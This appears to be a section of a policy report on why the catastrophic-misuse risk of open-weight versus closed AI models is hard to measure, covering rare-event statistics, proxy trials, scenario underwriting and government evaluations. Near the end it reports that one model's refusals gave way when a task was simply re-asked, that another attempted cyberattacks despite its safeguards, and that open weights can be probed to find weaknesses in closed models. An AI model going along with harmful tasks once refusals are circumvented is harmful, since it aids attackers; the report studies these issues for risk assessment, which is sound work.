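The median expert in the same survey thought that, if AI progress is rapid, there is about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts attributed this risk to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They didn't estimate whether publishing the weights of leading models would raise or lower that risk.

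## Why the comparison is hard to test

Forecasts of catastrophic misuse matter more because researchers can't measure the risk directly. They can't give a new open-weight model to half of all would-be attackers and withhold it from the rest, and they can't wait for enough catastrophes to estimate the risk from. Benchmarks, laboratory trials and incident records each provide some of the evidence, but none overcomes all the obstacles.

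### What quiet years can show

Ten years without a large human-caused epidemic would hardly show whether the yearly risk was 0.3% or 1.5%, two of the experts' estimates from the 2025 survey. If the risk were the same each year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 97% at the lower estimate and 86% at the higher. Even fifty years would leave a lot of doubt, since the chances would be about 86% and 47%.

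| Years | Chance of no epidemic if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Chance of no epidemic if the yearly risk is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% |
| 50 | 86% | 47% |
| 100 | 74% | 22% |
| 250 | 47% | 2% |

Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, give the lower one only a 53% chance of being right. It would take about 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1, and the risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long. Even with a yearly risk of 20%, there would be an 11% chance of ten years without an epidemic.

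An actual epidemic would be more informative. The chance of at least one in ten years is 3% at the lower risk and 14% at the higher, so a single epidemic would raise the same person's confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 83%. But that would be evidence about the total risk. To learn anything about open weights, investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers had used, if any.

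Researchers can study smaller harms such as fraud and ransomware, which are common enough to count. However, the people behind them have different motives and need different skills from someone trying to start a pandemic, so researchers can infer little about the risk of a biological attack from a rise in ransomware.

### The missing second world

Researchers can't observe marginal risk directly, because they would have to compare the world after a release with the same world without it. Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because people can download weights across borders and a pandemic would also spread across them.

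ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues, for example, that restricting the best American models to a few hundred approved organisations has moved the frontier to Chinese open-weight releases without reducing attacks. That may be right, but to check it we would need to know how many attacks there would have been if anyone could have used the American models, and how fast Chinese developers would have progressed in that case.

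Open and closed models also influence each other. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update on safeguards, describes closed developers adopting techniques from open models and open research learning from closed ones. The influence can also be harmful. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their developers monitor use. If an attacker then got past the closed model's safeguards, an analyst could reasonably blame either release.

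The effects of open and closed models can't be separated cleanly. Suppose, for example, that attackers do best when they plan with a stronger closed model and use an open one to carry out the steps that a company would notice.

| Models available (illustrative) | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10,000 |
| Closed model only | 30,000 |
| Open-weight model only | 40,000 |
| Both | 100,000 |

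If the closed model comes out first, the open one adds 70,000 expected deaths a year. If the open model comes out first, it adds 30,000, and the closed one then adds 60,000. The two models and the final total are the same in both cases, so no amount of data on attacks could determine the open model's "true" share.

State programmes complicate the comparison further. An army may build on published weights, and a rival government may respond by starting a secret programme. If that secret programme caused deaths, they would count as state harm, even though the open release had helped bring the programme about.

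### Attackers and defenders adapt

Releasing a model can change how both attackers and defenders behave, and these changes can hide the release's effect. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find and exploit software flaws, cites a case in which silent automatic updates fixed half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Suppose a new open-weight model cut the time attackers needed to build a working attack from 41 days to 27, and software makers responded by switching to silent updates. Half the machines would still be vulnerable on the day of the attack. A study that counted infected machines would find no effect, even though the switch would have protected more machines if the model had not been released.

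Attackers also take time to adapt. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) compared topics on cybercrime forums with the release dates of AI models. Threads about jailbreaks and WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, increased only a few months later. A study that ended a month after a release could miss most of its effect, while one that ran for two years would also pick up the effects of later models.

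### Dangerous experiments and secret programmes

The most direct test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would be to have them try to make one with its help. Bengio and colleagues explain that such research, or even publishing its results, could break national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore usually measure how much a model helps with harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

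A trial that uses a harmless substitute for one stage of an attack may be a poor guide to the whole attack. Suppose an attack has three stages (obtaining materials, making the weapon and spreading it), each with a 10% chance of success, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A harmless trial finds that a model doubles people's success at the second stage. That result is consistent with at least three outcomes for the whole attack. If nothing else changes, two attempts in 1,000 will succeed. If the model also doubles success at the other stages, eight will. If the group cannot obtain the materials, none will, with or without the model.

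Publishing a full account of why novices failed would help other scientists check the study, but it would also show an attacker which mistakes to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say that evaluators sometimes withhold their results entirely for this kind of reason, and that data on how states use AI is often classified.

Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model thoroughly, but Casper and colleagues note that its spread and use are hard to track, which makes it difficult to weigh harms against benefits. Outsiders can neither test a secret military system nor see how it is used. There may be more published evidence of danger from open-weight models partly because they are the easiest to test.

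### Harms with no common measure

Even perfect forecasts of each harm might not produce a ranking, because analysts would still disagree about how many deaths would be as bad as a lasting dictatorship. Measuring both harms in years doesn't remove that judgement. Suppose that publishing a model would cause 5,000 extra deaths a year, each 40 years early, for a total of 200,000 lost years of life. Keeping it closed would instead create a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a dictator takes power over 100 million people for 40 years, which is an expected 400,000 years lived under dictatorship. Which harm is greater then depends on whether a year under dictatorship is more or less than half as bad as a lost year of life.

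On these invented figures, publishing is better only if a year under the dictatorship is more than half as bad as a year of life lost. More data on AI wouldn't settle how the two compare. Researchers could survey people, but those who have lived under repression may answer differently from those who haven't, and nobody can ask the people who will be born under the future regime.

Analysts don't have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other if one option is better on all of them. Otherwise, they could report deaths, economic damage and loss of freedom separately, and leave the weighing to an elected government. That would at least show the value judgement that a single score hides.

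### *Dark Speculation* and unlisted harms

Some harms are missing from the comparison because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Analysts can assign probabilities only to the first two groups. They also tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

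The simplest estimate of how often something happens is the number of events divided by the years of observation. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, this gives zero, however likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues propose addressing this problem by writing detailed stories and having a separate group of people judge them.

They take their model from American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, the process would work like this:

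1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and where somebody could have stopped it.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates of catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a figure for the total known risk and publishes it with the story.
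5. The agency writes a new story and the process begins again.

Each story adds its yearly frequency times its average damage to the risk estimate. Suppose one story describes an attack that would happen once in 200 years and kill a million people, or 5,000 a year on average. An analyst who doesn't use the method might have only a 20% chance of thinking of this attack, so they would underestimate the risk by 4,000 deaths a year on average.

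The method separates writers from underwriters because a vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable. The underwriters can accept that a story is frightening and still give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories with turning points, because these show where a government or company could intervene. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A surveillance system might catch the terrorist's questions to the model and prompt security agencies to check laboratories.

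That example suggests a way to compare the three kinds of system, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. An agency could write three versions of the same attack scenario, one with a closed model, one with a privately run open-weight model and one with a state's own system. The underwriters would have to say how much the lack of surveillance changed their estimate in the second version, and whether anyone could intervene in the third.

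The paper finds mathematically that speculation improves estimates, but this partly follows from its assumption that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. If they all exaggerated, more rounds would not correct their estimates, because there would be no real event to check them against. The paper does discuss overanxious underwriters, and the possibility that writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble past events. It also treats catastrophes as independent, although one new hacking technique could lead to several attacks in a row.

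The method ignores slow changes by design, which is a serious gap here. A government that used AI to tighten its control a little each year might never produce a sudden loss that an underwriter could price. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the stories could also give attackers ideas. They report no results from using the method on AI, and say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to try it.

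### Before-and-after studies

If a release makes a common harm more frequent, the increase might show up in later figures. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) compared weekly reports of malicious IP addresses (internet addresses used to launch attacks) before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It estimated an immediate rise of 1.12 million reports, followed by a slight decline that was not statistically significant.

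The paper calls this a correlation, and there is good reason not to infer causation. Criminals would need time to learn a new tool, so a jump caused by ChatGPT would probably not be immediate. Something else may have changed that week, such as how people reported addresses. ChatGPT is also a closed product, so the study provides no evidence about the effects of publishing weights.

Existing trends can mislead such studies too. *SoK* reports figures from the security company Mandiant on the average time from a software fix to the first observed attack on the flaw. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. By 2025 it was an estimated minus 7 days, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the fix. Someone comparing 2022 with 2025 could easily blame AI for a decline that began before models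 could find such flaws.

A better study would include a comparison group. Researchers could choose one kind of software that a new open-weight model can attack and another that it can't, and see whether attacks on the first kind rise faster. They could also study staged releases, where customers get the model on one date and the public gets the weights on a later one. A rise in attacks after the second date would suggest that releasing the weights caused it. But the 11-day gap planned for Kimi K3 would be too short if attackers take months to adapt.

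Closed models allow one more test, since a company can withdraw a model and researchers can see whether misuse falls.

### Trials with an open-weight group

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems. METR argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. A trial that compared an altered open-weight model with the best one attackers already had could therefore add a third group that uses a closed model with its usual safeguards.

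The practical difficulty is recruiting enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each of three groups, or about 1,300 in all. The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants. Easier tasks need fewer people, and about 185 per group would be enough to detect a difference like the 14 percentage points seen in growing cells.

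Testing models on harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones can remove the main difference between open and closed models. A closed model's filters may allow questions about harmless bacteria but block similar questions about a dangerous pathogen. Researchers might then find the models equally helpful when they would not be for a real attacker. They could avoid this by adjusting the filters to treat the harmless task as dangerous.

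The results would also depend on how well people used the models. METR notes that 40% of participants in the 2025 trial never uploaded an image, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain the failure. Outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A fairer test of an open-weight model's danger would let a skilled team prepare the model and its tools before the novices began.

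### Registered predictions

METR found it very useful to have predictions on record before the laboratory trial, because nobody could then claim to have expected the result all along. The Belfer Center has taken the same approach to real attacks with its predictions about AI-enabled terrorism, but these will be slow to test because such attacks are very rare.

People who disagree about open weights should look for common events about which they would make different predictions. *SoK* found that real attacks had not yet matched what models could do in demonstrations, and that the median time between a flaw being publicly recorded and an attack on it being listed had not changed noticeably. Someone who expects open-weight hacking tools to make a large difference soon could predict that this time will fall sharply in the year after GLM-5.3's release, while someone who thinks attackers lack the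 motive or organisation to use the tools could predict little change. A fall might have other causes, but no change would count against the first view.

### Government tests under the same conditions

Government institutes can give open and closed models identical tasks, which avoids the differences between companies' own tests, but treating the models equally is still difficult. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from a wider range of tests.

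Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. In its separate study, UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but that asking again a few times was enough to overcome the refusal.

The closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, so the joint test ranked models by ability. A ranking by how much help an attacker gets could be different. Suppose a closed model can complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks, but attackers get past its safeguards only one time in five. They would complete 12% of the tasks. An open-weight model that can complete only 30%, but has nothing to block attackers, would be more than twice as useful to them. If attackers got past the closed model's safeguards two times in three, they would complete 40% of the tasks with it, and the closed model would be more useful.

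Institutes could therefore test each closed model twice, once without safeguards and once as the public gets it, and give testers a fixed amount of time and money to get past the safeguards. *SoK* lists identity checks on users as a defence that companies have adopted with no measured effect on misuse. Perhaps nobody has measured the effect, but it would be well worth measuring because these checks are one of the main safeguards a developer gives up by publishing weights.

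Public tests of this kind can't include a secret military model. A government could privately run the same tasks on its own system and on an open-weight one, but everyone else would have to trust its account of the results.
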